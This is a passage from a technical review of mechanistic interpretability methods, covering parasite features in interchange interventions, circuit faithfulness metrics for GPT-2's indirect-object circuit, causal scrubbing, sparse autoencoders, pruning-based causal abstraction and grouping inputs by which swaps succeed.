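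The adder from the beginning of this section supports the reply. Its output depends only on S + z, so it ignores changes in S − z, the perpendicular combination of the two units. Changing S while holding z fixed changes both S + z and S − z, so the correct direction for S lies at 45 degrees to the ignored one. Rejecting every direction with an ignored part would rule out the only direction that isolates S. An ignored part is a reason to examine a direction more closely, but it isn't enough to reject it.

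Perhaps we can instead look at the activations that a swap creates. In the three-unit example, the second unit is 1 after the swap, which no ordinary input produces. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant and colleagues (2025) call such activity a divergent representation and distinguish harmless cases from pernicious ones. A divergence is harmless if it only affects what the later layers don't use, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive when the network runs normally.

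Every useful interchange intervention creates a new combination of activations, so a researcher has to ask what that combination does as well as how unusual it is.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that the problem can arise without any silent pathway. A network may use two directions for unrelated purposes. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, for example by whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. A steering direction changes the output, for example from a singular verb to a plural one. If an alignment map links the two, a swap reads the gender from the first direction and changes the verb through the second. The network then appears to have a variable through which gender determines the verb's number, which Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature.

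Their main theorem states when a linear map can create one. The network must have a steering direction, so that the output is of one kind when the activation along it is above some threshold and of the other kind when it is below minus that threshold. It must also have a discriminative direction, with the two groups on opposite sides of a gap, and the two directions must not be parallel. Finally, each group must be compact enough:

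$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

The spread is the largest distance along the discriminative direction between two members of the same group, and every member lies more than δ_disc from the midpoint. Along the steering direction, δ_steer is the threshold, max is the largest distance of any activation from zero, and gap is the smallest distance between any activation and a threshold.

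The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by some factor, and moves the activations that far along the steering direction. When source and base belong to different groups, the difference is more than 2δ_disc, and the move must be long enough to carry any activation past the opposite threshold. When they belong to the same group, the difference is at most the spread, and the move must be too short to reach a threshold. The condition guarantees that some factor meets both requirements.

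For example, suppose δ_disc is 0.9, the spread is 0.2, the steering threshold is 1, the furthest activation is 2 and the gap is 0.5. The factor must be at least 3/1.8, or about 1.67, and less than 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. With a factor of 2, a swap between groups moves the activations by more than 3.6, enough to take them from −2 to beyond 1. A swap within a group moves them by at most 0.4, which is less than the gap and so changes nothing.

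The proof also requires the network to give the same answers as the high-level model on ordinary inputs, as every exact abstraction does, although the theorem does not list this assumption. A second theorem covers rotations. Because rotations can't amplify, the groups must be further apart than the steering direction requires. They must also be compact.

These conditions do not require the two directions to be related. Sutter and colleagues expect such pairs to be common, because activations naturally cluster by features of the input.

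#### Gender and the number of a verb

The first experiment used Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. Sentences began with phrases such as "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter". In the proposed high-level model, "man" takes a singular verb ("is") and "woman" takes a plural one ("are"). Pythia doesn't follow this rule. It normally assigns "is" a higher probability than "are" after both phrases, as English requires, because both subjects are singular.

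The researchers used an alignment map slightly more flexible than an ordinary DAS rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The first of these is then swapped between the two sentences in a pair. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Since many verbs can continue such a sentence, they measured how strongly a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. The map produced large shifts in many layers. Ordinary rotations produced some shift, but not reliably.

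In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible map. This may be because ordinary DAS finds parasites there too, but Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

The experiment shows that a researcher can control the verb with a variable that no sensible account of the network would include. It cannot demonstrate an exact abstraction, because Pythia does not follow the rule. To see how the control worked, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the output at each point. Sentences about men and sentences about women separated along one diagonal, and the regions for singular and plural verbs separated along the other.

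They then did the same for a real rule, that a subject's number determines its verb's number. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the singular region, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. Researchers can check for this pattern, because when a variable is genuine, ordinary activations should already lie where the network gives the corresponding output.

#### The carried one in Llama

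Nobody would propose the gender rule, so it is harmless. The second experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, from the MIB benchmark. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, a successful swap removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these sums correctly, but in the MIB benchmark DAS reached only 65% in the best layer.

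With the more flexible map, the swaps became highly accurate. But the picture of the space looked like the one for gender, with the sums separated along one diagonal and the changes in output along the other. Without that picture, a researcher might conclude from the accuracy that Llama does use a carry and that DAS had been too limited to find it.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace from layer 20, where the swaps worked best, and had Llama do the sums again. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, give or take 0.13 points. If Llama depended on this subspace for the carry, we would expect it to fail on many sums with a carry.

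The researchers caution that language models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use the subspace. They could not run this test for the gender rule because there was no correct performance to lose.

A further experiment avoids the problem of compensation. The researchers still used the carry to set the variable's value, but required the variable to change the answer by n instead of 10, for each n from 1 to 9. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every n. Carrying a one has nothing to do with adding 3 or 7 to the answer, so these nine variables are certainly parasites. The variable that changes the answer by 10 passes the same test in the same way, so we have no good reason to treat its score differently.

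Testing on new data did not expose these parasites. In another experiment, the researchers linked the topic of a review to its sentiment, so that swapping a sentence about food for one about entertainment would change the judgement. This worked on nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, and raised the probability of the target judgement relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average. New data can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but a parasite feature relies on two stable directions, so it carries over to new examples.

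Parasites are also harder to detect than dormant pathways. The discriminative direction may carry information that the network uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs. The swap can then put the network in a state that it often reaches on other inputs but not on this one, which a check for unnatural activations could easily miss.

The weak point of the account is its definition of unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues define them informally, as directions that operate independently in the network, and offer conditions that they think are usually sufficient. We can use what we know about English to judge whether the directions for gender and verb number are related, but for a proposed variable in an unfamiliar task, this may be what the researcher wants to find out.

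The experiments also do not show that Llama has no carry variable. It might store one non-linearly, or somewhere the experiments didn't search. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model computes sums from several repeating signals, a method that may not need a separate carry variable. The high-level model itself may be wrong, in which case a more flexible map would only hide the error.

### Controls that change the variable

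The experiment with n from 1 to 9 suggests a general control. A researcher can use the same method at the same site to look for a variable that the network surely does not have. If that variable scores as well as the proposed one, the score does not support the proposal. The proposed variable might still be real, but the researcher needs other evidence for it.

Other studies from 2026 change the information in the source and keep everything else as similar as possible. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies the activity of certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, from one prompt to another. One control uses a source prompt that follows the same rule with different words, so any remaining effect must come from something the two sets of words share, such as the rule. A second control copies the activity of the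 same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if the original swap outperforms both controls.

Swaps also differ in size, and a large change to a layer may affect the output regardless of what the change represents. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, therefore compares each intervention with an arbitrary change of the same size in the same place.

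Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, combines several such controls. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made them 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. He then asked each model to explain its answer and tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue.

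Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue had named.

Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions that predicted which option the cue had named. In the strongest case, the fit had an R² of 0.95, and intervening along the direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with similar statistical properties. But when he repeated the fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled, the resulting direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with changes of similar size. A random direction can therefore be too weak a control, because it has not been through the same fitting procedure.

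A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one measure, but the real and scrambled directions had changed the activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. Changing the cue to name another option also made it disagree with the answer the model had to explain, so the design changed two things at once. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control only that a causal role is "not established", because the model might use the cue through a pathway he did not test.

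A consistent but absurd rule, such as the one linking gender to the number of a verb, is a stronger control for DAS than scrambled labels because the search can learn it. Scrambled labels have no pattern that could carry over to held-out pairs, so the search's score on those pairs will fall to chance even when the method is prone to parasites.

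## Experiments that select from the network's own components

Controls can show that a researcher has proposed the wrong variable, but they cannot supply a better one. For example, researchers studying networks trained to play the board game Othello reasonably began by looking for a record of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Others later found that the network distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's, so the label it gives each piece switches every turn. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use this case to argue for searches that need no hypothesis. In such a search, the researcher lists parts of the network, measures how much each one affects a behaviour, keeps those that matter, and only then works out what they do.

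### Types of unit

To measure how much a part z matters, researchers usually compute its indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(x\mid z=z_1)-m\big(x\mid do(z=z_2)\big)$$

Here m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the value that z normally takes, and z₂ is a replacement. Suppose one unit of an adder holds S = x + y. On [1, 3, 5], the adder returns 9. If we set the unit to 0, the adder returns 5, so the indirect effect is 4. If we set the unit to 9, its average over all pairs of digits, the adder returns 14 and the indirect effect is −5, so even the sign of the effect depends on the replacement.

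The survey compares types of unit by how finely they divide the network, how many there are, whether they belong to the network or come from extra training, and how easily people can interpret them.

| Unit | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a whole layer | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | It carries many features at once, and changing it has side effects |
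| Single neuron | It is small and easy to list | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Group of neurons | It can capture a concept spread over several neurons | There are too many groups to test, and each may still mix concepts |
| Attention head | There are fewer heads than neurons, and many relate several words to one another | It usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate for its removal |
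| Subspace of several directions | It can isolate a variable spread over a whole layer | Finding it usually takes a hypothesis or labelled data |
| Single direction, including a sparse autoencoder feature | People can often interpret it more easily | There are infinitely many, and finding one takes extra training |

Researchers can test every neuron or attention head in turn, which takes one run of the network per component. The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so testing each head takes 144 runs per input, and testing every set of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴. Faster methods use gradients to estimate all the individual effects in a few runs without replacing any component, but according to the survey, these estimates are sometimes wrong.

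Which unit to choose depends on the purpose. In their 2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues consider layers, heads or neurons sufficient if the goal is only to find where a behaviour arises. They suggest subspaces for testing a definite hypothesis, and fine-grained directions such as sparse autoencoder features for explaining a behaviour without a hypothesis. The case for those features now looks weaker. The survey cited a study in which ablating them worked better than ablating neurons, but in the later MIB benchmark they were no better than neurons at isolating a given variable.

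### Finding a circuit and naming its parts

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann", the name that isn't repeated.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads near the end of the network had a large effect. These heads attended mostly to the correct name and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. In a test of copying, the name appeared among a name mover's five highest-ranked words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20%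 for an average head.

They next looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attended, and found some that steer attention away from the repeated name. Those heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

If the circuit relies on repetition, as this description implies, a second mention of the correct name should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated the correct name, GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, the rate was 0.4%. The result supports the labels that the researchers gave the heads, although they concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The evidence for their interpretation of other heads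 is weaker. Some of these heads make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this protects the model from confident mistakes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check whether they had chosen the right heads, Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Let M be the whole network and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. K is a set of components that the researcher also removes, and the backslash means "without". The three criteria are:

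- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K inside C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K in the rest of C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues explain why all three are needed with an imaginary network that contains two identical circuits, A and B, and gives the right answer if either works. Let F be 1 when the network succeeds and 0 when it fails.

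If a researcher keeps only half of A, F falls to 0, so the choice fails on faithfulness. If she keeps all of A and drops B, F is still 1, so the choice is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because when she removes A from both the explanation and the network, the explanation has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 1.

If she keeps A, B and a component that does nothing, the choice is faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing the idle component never changes F, whatever else she removes. The set K matters because every part of A is necessary once she has removed B, but if she removes nothing else, taking out any single part of A leaves F unchanged, since B takes over. A researcher who tested components one at a time would therefore conclude that she could drop all of them.

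GPT-2 small has a similar kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name. Whether to keep these backup heads depends on what the explanation should predict. An explanation of ordinary runs might leave them out, since other heads normally move the correct name to the output. But that explanation would wrongly predict that GPT-2 fails without its name movers.

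The circuit of 26 heads had an F of 3.10, or 87% of the full network's 3.56. A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct answer, was about as faithful, but tests that removed random sets of heads or whole groups showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests. It has too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers also ran a search that added components to the removed set K one at a time to make the mismatch between circuit and network as large as possible. The search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost the whole effect. In the minimality test, removing each component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some K. The experiments therefore give better evidence that the chosen heads matter than that the circuit includes every head that matters.

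### What an ablation removes

All these scores depend on what replaces an ablated activation. Suppose a head outputs 9 for one name and 11 for another, and later layers work properly only if they receive more than 5. Setting the head's output to its mean of 10 removes the information about the name, but setting it to 0 also stops the later layers from working. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason, and used means instead. They calculated the means on sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name should come next but removed the information about which name occurs twice.

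A resampled value, taken from one other input, also keeps whatever all the inputs share. But means and resampled values can give different scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit with several variations of the ablation method. Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination of methods, the circuit recovered from less than 0% to more than 100% of the logit difference.

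The combination closest to the original hypothesis ablates individual connections and respects word positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit on its own favoured the correct name more strongly than the full network does. Whether that is good depends on how faithfulness is defined. According to the survey by Mueller and colleagues, some researchers want a circuit to reproduce everything the network does, including components that hurt its performance, while others want only the components that produce good performance. A circuit that leaves out the heads opposing the correct answer might look better by the second standard and worse by the first.

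#### Averages that hide errors

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. If we average first, the circuit recovers 3.5/4.1, or 85%. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on one prompt and 500% on the other, an average of 287.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the original 87% describes the circuit's average behaviour, not its behaviour on a typical sentence. IIA checks every output separately, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

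How well GPT-2 does the task depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues report that it ranks the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study sparse features, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ, but the figures probably differ mainly because the model can rank the correct name above the repeated one and still rank a third word above both.

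#### Two correct circuits for one network

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. A circuit can leave this connection out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but must keep it under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

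Earlier researchers had searched for a circuit with three methods based on resampling, but treated the circuit required by zero ablation as the correct one. By that standard, all three methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit required by resampling, they found that all three had recovered it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In GPT-2, zero ablation tests which components make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests which components make it output the right name, given that it will output one. This difference explains some of the variation in scores, and researchers can address it by stating which question they are asking. It doesn't explain why Miller and colleagues also found that the score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the means, since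 researchers don't choose a sample size to ask a different question about the network.

The circuit also scored better on sentences that mention the repeated name first (BABA) than on those that mention the correct name first (ABBA). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in four circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each from a different prompt variant and each with 5% of the network's connections. All four scored higher on BABA than on ABBA, including the one found on ABBA sentences, which scored 0.20 on BABA and −0.12 on ABBA. When each circuit was tested on the variant it was found on, faithfulness ranged from 0.40 down to −0.85, with the lowest score on sentences with three people. An automatic search can therefore return a circuit that fails even on the kind of sentence used to find it, and a fixed size may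 be too small for some variants.

### Causal scrubbing

Mean ablation tests whether everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, but not what the parts inside the circuit represent. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher proposes a high-level model and matches its variables to parts of the network. She then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that gives the matching variable the same value. Parts that the model leaves out take their activations from random inputs. If the high-level model and the matching are right, these replacements should not affect the network's performance.

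In the adder, for example, we might hypothesize that one unit holds S and another holds z. On the base [1, 3, 5], we can replace the first unit's value with its value on [2, 2, 9], where S is also 4, and the second unit's with its value on [7, 0, 5], where z is also 5. The output should still be 9. If the first unit held x alone, the replacement would change it from 1 to 2 and might change the output.

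Interchange tests also change the high-level variables, whereas causal scrubbing keeps them all the same. The two methods can therefore give different results for a hypothesis that claims too much.

Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis about the adder. Suppose the hypothesis is that each of the two units stores the entire input, and that the network computes the total from each unit and returns the average of the two totals. In fact, one unit holds only S and the other only z. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace a unit's value only with its value on an input with the same x, y and z. That input is the base itself, so no replacement changes anything, and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention on the first unit, with base [1, 3, 5] and source [4, 5, 6], shows that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis predicts the average of 15 and 9, which is 12, but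 the network returns 9 + 5 = 14.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in other respects. Interchange interventions normally leave the dropped variables at their base values, while scrubbing replaces them and so tests whether the researcher was right to drop them. It also treats each path from input to output as having its own copy of the components along it. A researcher can then claim that a head matters to one later head but not to another, and test this by giving the two paths different inputs. The full method is often impractical because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers also usually judge the result by average performance, which lets errors cancel, as they do in the faithfulness score for GPT-2.

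### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as

$$h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+e$$

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and e is the reconstruction error. A common training procedure minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features for each input, although its dictionary may contain many more features than the layer has neurons.

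Training the autoencoder produces a finite list of features without reference to any task. Researchers then choose from this list by measuring each feature's indirect effect on the behaviour, which is necessary because the autoencoder learns to describe the activations and not how the network uses them. They, or a language model, label the chosen features by looking at the inputs that activate them most. These labels need checking, since Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that they often fit inputs on which the feature is inactive and miss inputs on which it is active.

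#### What the error can contain

No sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly, and even a small part that it misses can be important. For example, a layer might have two independent units, one with a variance of 10,000 and no effect on the output, and another with a variance of 1 that completely determines the output. A dictionary that reproduces only the first unit captures 99.99% of the variance but no information about the output.

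A researcher can treat the reconstruction error as one more variable and measure its indirect effect. The features and the error together reproduce the activations exactly, but keeping the error leaves part of the explanation without an interpretation. Dropping it, like dropping any other variable, means claiming that the network does not need what it contains, and the size of the error alone cannot justify that claim.

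#### Splitting and merging

The size of the dictionary affects which variables the autoencoder finds. Suppose a layer represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes, with a direction of length 1 for each colour and each shape, all at right angles to one another. A dictionary of 20 features can give each colour and each shape its own feature. A red square then activates two features with a strength of 1 each, and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2.

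A dictionary of 100 features has room for every combination. A single "red square" feature can represent the same object with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, because its direction has length 1 and the object's activation has length √2. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the combinations. "Red" has split into ten features, each of which merges it with a different shape.

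This calculation shows which solution has the lowest training penalty, though a real autoencoder may not find it. It still implies that finding "red square" in a dictionary is weak evidence that the network uses that combination as one variable. We can test this by changing the colour in the activations while keeping the shape the same. If the output changes in the same way for all ten shapes, a high-level model should keep colour as a separate variable, whatever the dictionary contains.

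Mueller and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct features of a language model in advance, so researchers judge an autoencoder by its reconstruction error. In the example with colours and shapes, both dictionaries have an error of zero, so this measure cannot distinguish them.

### Selection by pruning

Engineers who want smaller networks must also decide which units they can remove without spoiling the output. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, treats this selection as a way to build a causal abstraction. The method freezes some units at constants and keeps the rest. The next layer's biases can absorb the constants, which leaves a smaller network that serves as the high-level model. Each retained variable is a unit of the original network, so there is no flexible alignment map that could perform the network's computation itself.

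#### The cost of freezing a unit

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each of n sample inputs s, let aₛ be the unit's activation, gₛ the slope of the loss as the activation changes, and hₛ its curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes. The cost of freezing the unit at c is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s\Big[g_s\,(c-a_s)+\tfrac12\,h_s\,(c-a_s)^2\Big]$$

If the slope is zero on every sample and the curvature is the same positive number h on all of them, the best constant is the unit's mean, and the cost is

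$$\tfrac12\,h\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

If one unit has variance 4 and curvature 0.1, and another has variance 1 and curvature 1, freezing the first raises the loss by 0.2 and freezing the second raises it by 0.5. A common pruning rule removes the unit with the lowest variance, so it would remove the second and do more damage. The rule is safe only if all the units in the layer have the same curvature.

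The formula holds only if the slope is zero on every sample and the curvature is the same on every sample. If the slope is zero only on average, the increase in loss includes a further term that can differ between units. If the curvature varies between samples, the mean is no longer the best constant. Suppose the slope is zero everywhere, and a unit is 0 on half the samples, where the curvature is 1, and 10 on the other half, where the curvature is 3. Freezing the unit at its mean of 5 raises the loss by 25, while freezing it at 7.5 raises the loss by 18.75. Mean ablation can therefore exaggerate how much a network depends on a unit.

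Variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In networks whose units set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, we can triple a unit's activation and divide its outgoing weights by three without changing the network's output. Doing this to the second unit in the example raises its variance from 1 to 9 and lowers its curvature from 1 to 1/9. Freezing it still increases the loss by 0.5, but the variance rule now removes the other unit. Asiaee proposes a score that avoids this problem by multiplying a unit's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The product estimates how far freezing the unit would move the network's output scores.

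#### Tests of the pruned networks

Asiaee randomly rescaled the units of two trained image classifiers, by factors between 0.01 and 100, and compared which half of the units each rule kept before and after. The weighted score always kept the same units. With variance alone, the overlap in the smaller classifier was 0.346, close to the score of about 0.33 expected from two random choices (identical sets would score 1). The test is artificial, since the factors were random and covered a huge range, but it shows that the variance rule can give different explanations of two networks that compute the same function.

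The next test used interchange interventions to compare the original classifiers, without rescaling, with their pruned versions. Each cell gives the IIA as a percentage. The curvature rule estimates a slope and a curvature for every sample.

| Rule | Small classifier, 75% / 50% / 25% of units kept | ResNet-56, 75% / 50% / 25% of units kept |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and outgoing weights | 85.8 / 67.5 / 48.3 | 62.8 / 36.9 / 15.9 |
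| Variance alone | 85.0 / 66.6 / 45.6 | 62.0 / 36.1 / 15.2 |
| Curvature | 72.0 / 58.2 / 45.5 | 53.8 / 30.3 / 12.8 |

The weighted score had only a small advantage over variance alone, and Asiaee reports that the differences in the small classifier were not significant with 75% and 50% of units kept. Surprisingly, the curvature rule did worst, although it uses the most information about each unit. With 75% of the small classifier's units kept, it did no better than choosing units at random, which scored 72.3%.

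One reason is that the increase in loss from freezing several units together can differ from the sum of the increases from freezing each one alone. Suppose two units are always equal, each with variance 1, and the loss depends on their sum with a curvature of 1. Freezing either unit raises the loss by 0.5, but freezing both raises it by 2, because their sum has a variance of 4. If the units always had opposite values, freezing both would leave the loss unchanged. Asiaee found that such interactions were large in the small classifier. Recalculating the curvature scores halfway through pruning raised the IIA from 58.4% to 61.4% with half the units kept. The backup heads in GPT-2 present the same difficulty, since the effect of removing one component depends on which others are still there.

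Asiaee also derives a guarantee that does not depend on how someone chose the units. Let γ be the smallest gap between the original network's highest and second-highest output scores under the interventions tested, and let D be the average squared distance between the two networks' output scores. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}\ge 1-\frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

For example, if γ is 2 and D is 0.1, the IIA is at least 90%. The guarantee is weak when the top scores are nearly tied for some inputs, because a tiny change in the scores can then change the answer. A more general version allows for a proportion of such inputs.

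Ordinary accuracy would have hidden most of the damage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, selecting units by the weighted score left 256 of 512. The pruned network still classified 98.0% of test images correctly, but its IIA was only 78.2%. Further training hides even more. Asiaee pruned units in one block of an image transformer and then trained each pruned version for ten more epochs. Every version, including those with randomly chosen units, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy of 84.62%, and the best score came from a random choice. This is good news for engineers but a warning for anyone explaining the original network, because further training can make up for a bad choice of units by changing the computation.

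Asiaee's reduced networks specify which units to keep and predict what happens when someone changes them, but they don't identify what the units represent, so even a well-chosen set of units is an incomplete explanation. A model with 128 unnamed units may be small enough to run with little compute and still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

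## Experiments that compare explanations across inputs

Suppose a network computes "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are independent facts about the input, each true half the time. A researcher tests a site that carries only C, but her high-level model treats it as the final output. When she copies the site's activation from a run on the source input into a run on the base input, the high-level model predicts the source's output, but the network computes its output from the source's C and the base's A and B.

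If C is true in the source, the predicted and actual outputs are both true. If C is false in the source, the high-level model predicts the source's value of "A and B", while the network returns the base's value. These agree only if "A and B" is true in both inputs or false in both. If p is the chance that A and B are both true, then

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)$$

Here p is 1/4, so the IIA is 0.8125. With the same network, site and high-level model, the IIA would be 1 if the researcher tested only inputs on which A and B are not both true (p = 0), or only inputs on which they are (p = 1). Its lowest value is 0.75, when p is 1/2.

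The perfect score when p is 0 is stronger evidence than the perfect score when p is 1. When p is 0, the output is the same as C, and a swap that had no effect on the network would match the prediction only half the time. When p is 1, the output is true on every input, so even a swap at a site that the network ignores would score 100%. A narrow choice of inputs let a wrong explanation pass in the two-input puzzle too. Here, the inputs on which the explanation fails also help show what it lacks.

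### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use such failures to improve a high-level model. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the explanation, not a sign that the network can't do the task. They then test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs and draw a graph that joins two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.

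An explanation works perfectly on a set of inputs if every two of them are joined. When Geiger and colleagues searched for such sets in BERT, they left two examples unjoined if even one swap failed. Li and colleagues accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are joined. Their search starts from each of the ten inputs joined to the most others and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined. They take the largest resulting group, remove it from the graph and search again. The remaining inputs form the last group. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either simple labels for the input or features from a sparse autoencoder.

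Li and colleagues' first experiment used GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(A and B) or C" from six symbols. A is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, B if the first and last differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. The network was right 99.7% of the time. They began with a high-level model whose only variable was the output. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the final position, but it also found an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78, close to the 0.81 we would expect from a site that carries only C.

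At this earlier site, the inputs fell into two groups, a larger one where "A and B" was always false and a smaller one where it was always true. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the high-level model. Using DAS, they then found a nearly perfect match for it at a later position, and in a separate search they found C at the original site.

The output is always true in the second group, so the high IIA there isn't evidence for anything. The division between the groups points to the missing variable, but it depends on how common each kind of input is. If A and B were both true half the time, the inputs on which C is true would form a third group of the same size, and all swaps within it would succeed too. The search could then have returned that group first, which would have suggested a different repair.

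Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for "A and B" at a still earlier site, where its IIA was imperfect, and the new groups differed in whether A was true. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". The nearly perfect match for "A and B" supports this, since the second algorithm has no such variable. But they report searches only for A, B, C and "A and B", and a fair comparison would also include "A or C".

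The second round is also harder to interpret than the first. When A is false, "A and B" is false too, so a swap with no effect would pass. When A is true, "A and B" is the same as B, so a high score suggests that the site carries B, even though the separate search found A there.

### When a model loses its place in a list

In most tasks, unlike the logic task, researchers don't know a correct formula in advance, and an explanation that works on simple inputs can fail on longer ones. One such task is keeping track of which things belong together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a language model has to return "Ann". Earlier researchers, who mostly used short lists, concluded that models find the position of the group that mentions pie and then return the name at that position.

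Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this positional mechanism on lists of up to 20 groups. They compared it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word in the question to look up its partner, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer word itself. A transformer may need the reflexive mechanism because it processes text from left to right. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet processed "tea", so it can't store "tea" with "Tim" to help answer "Who loves tea?"

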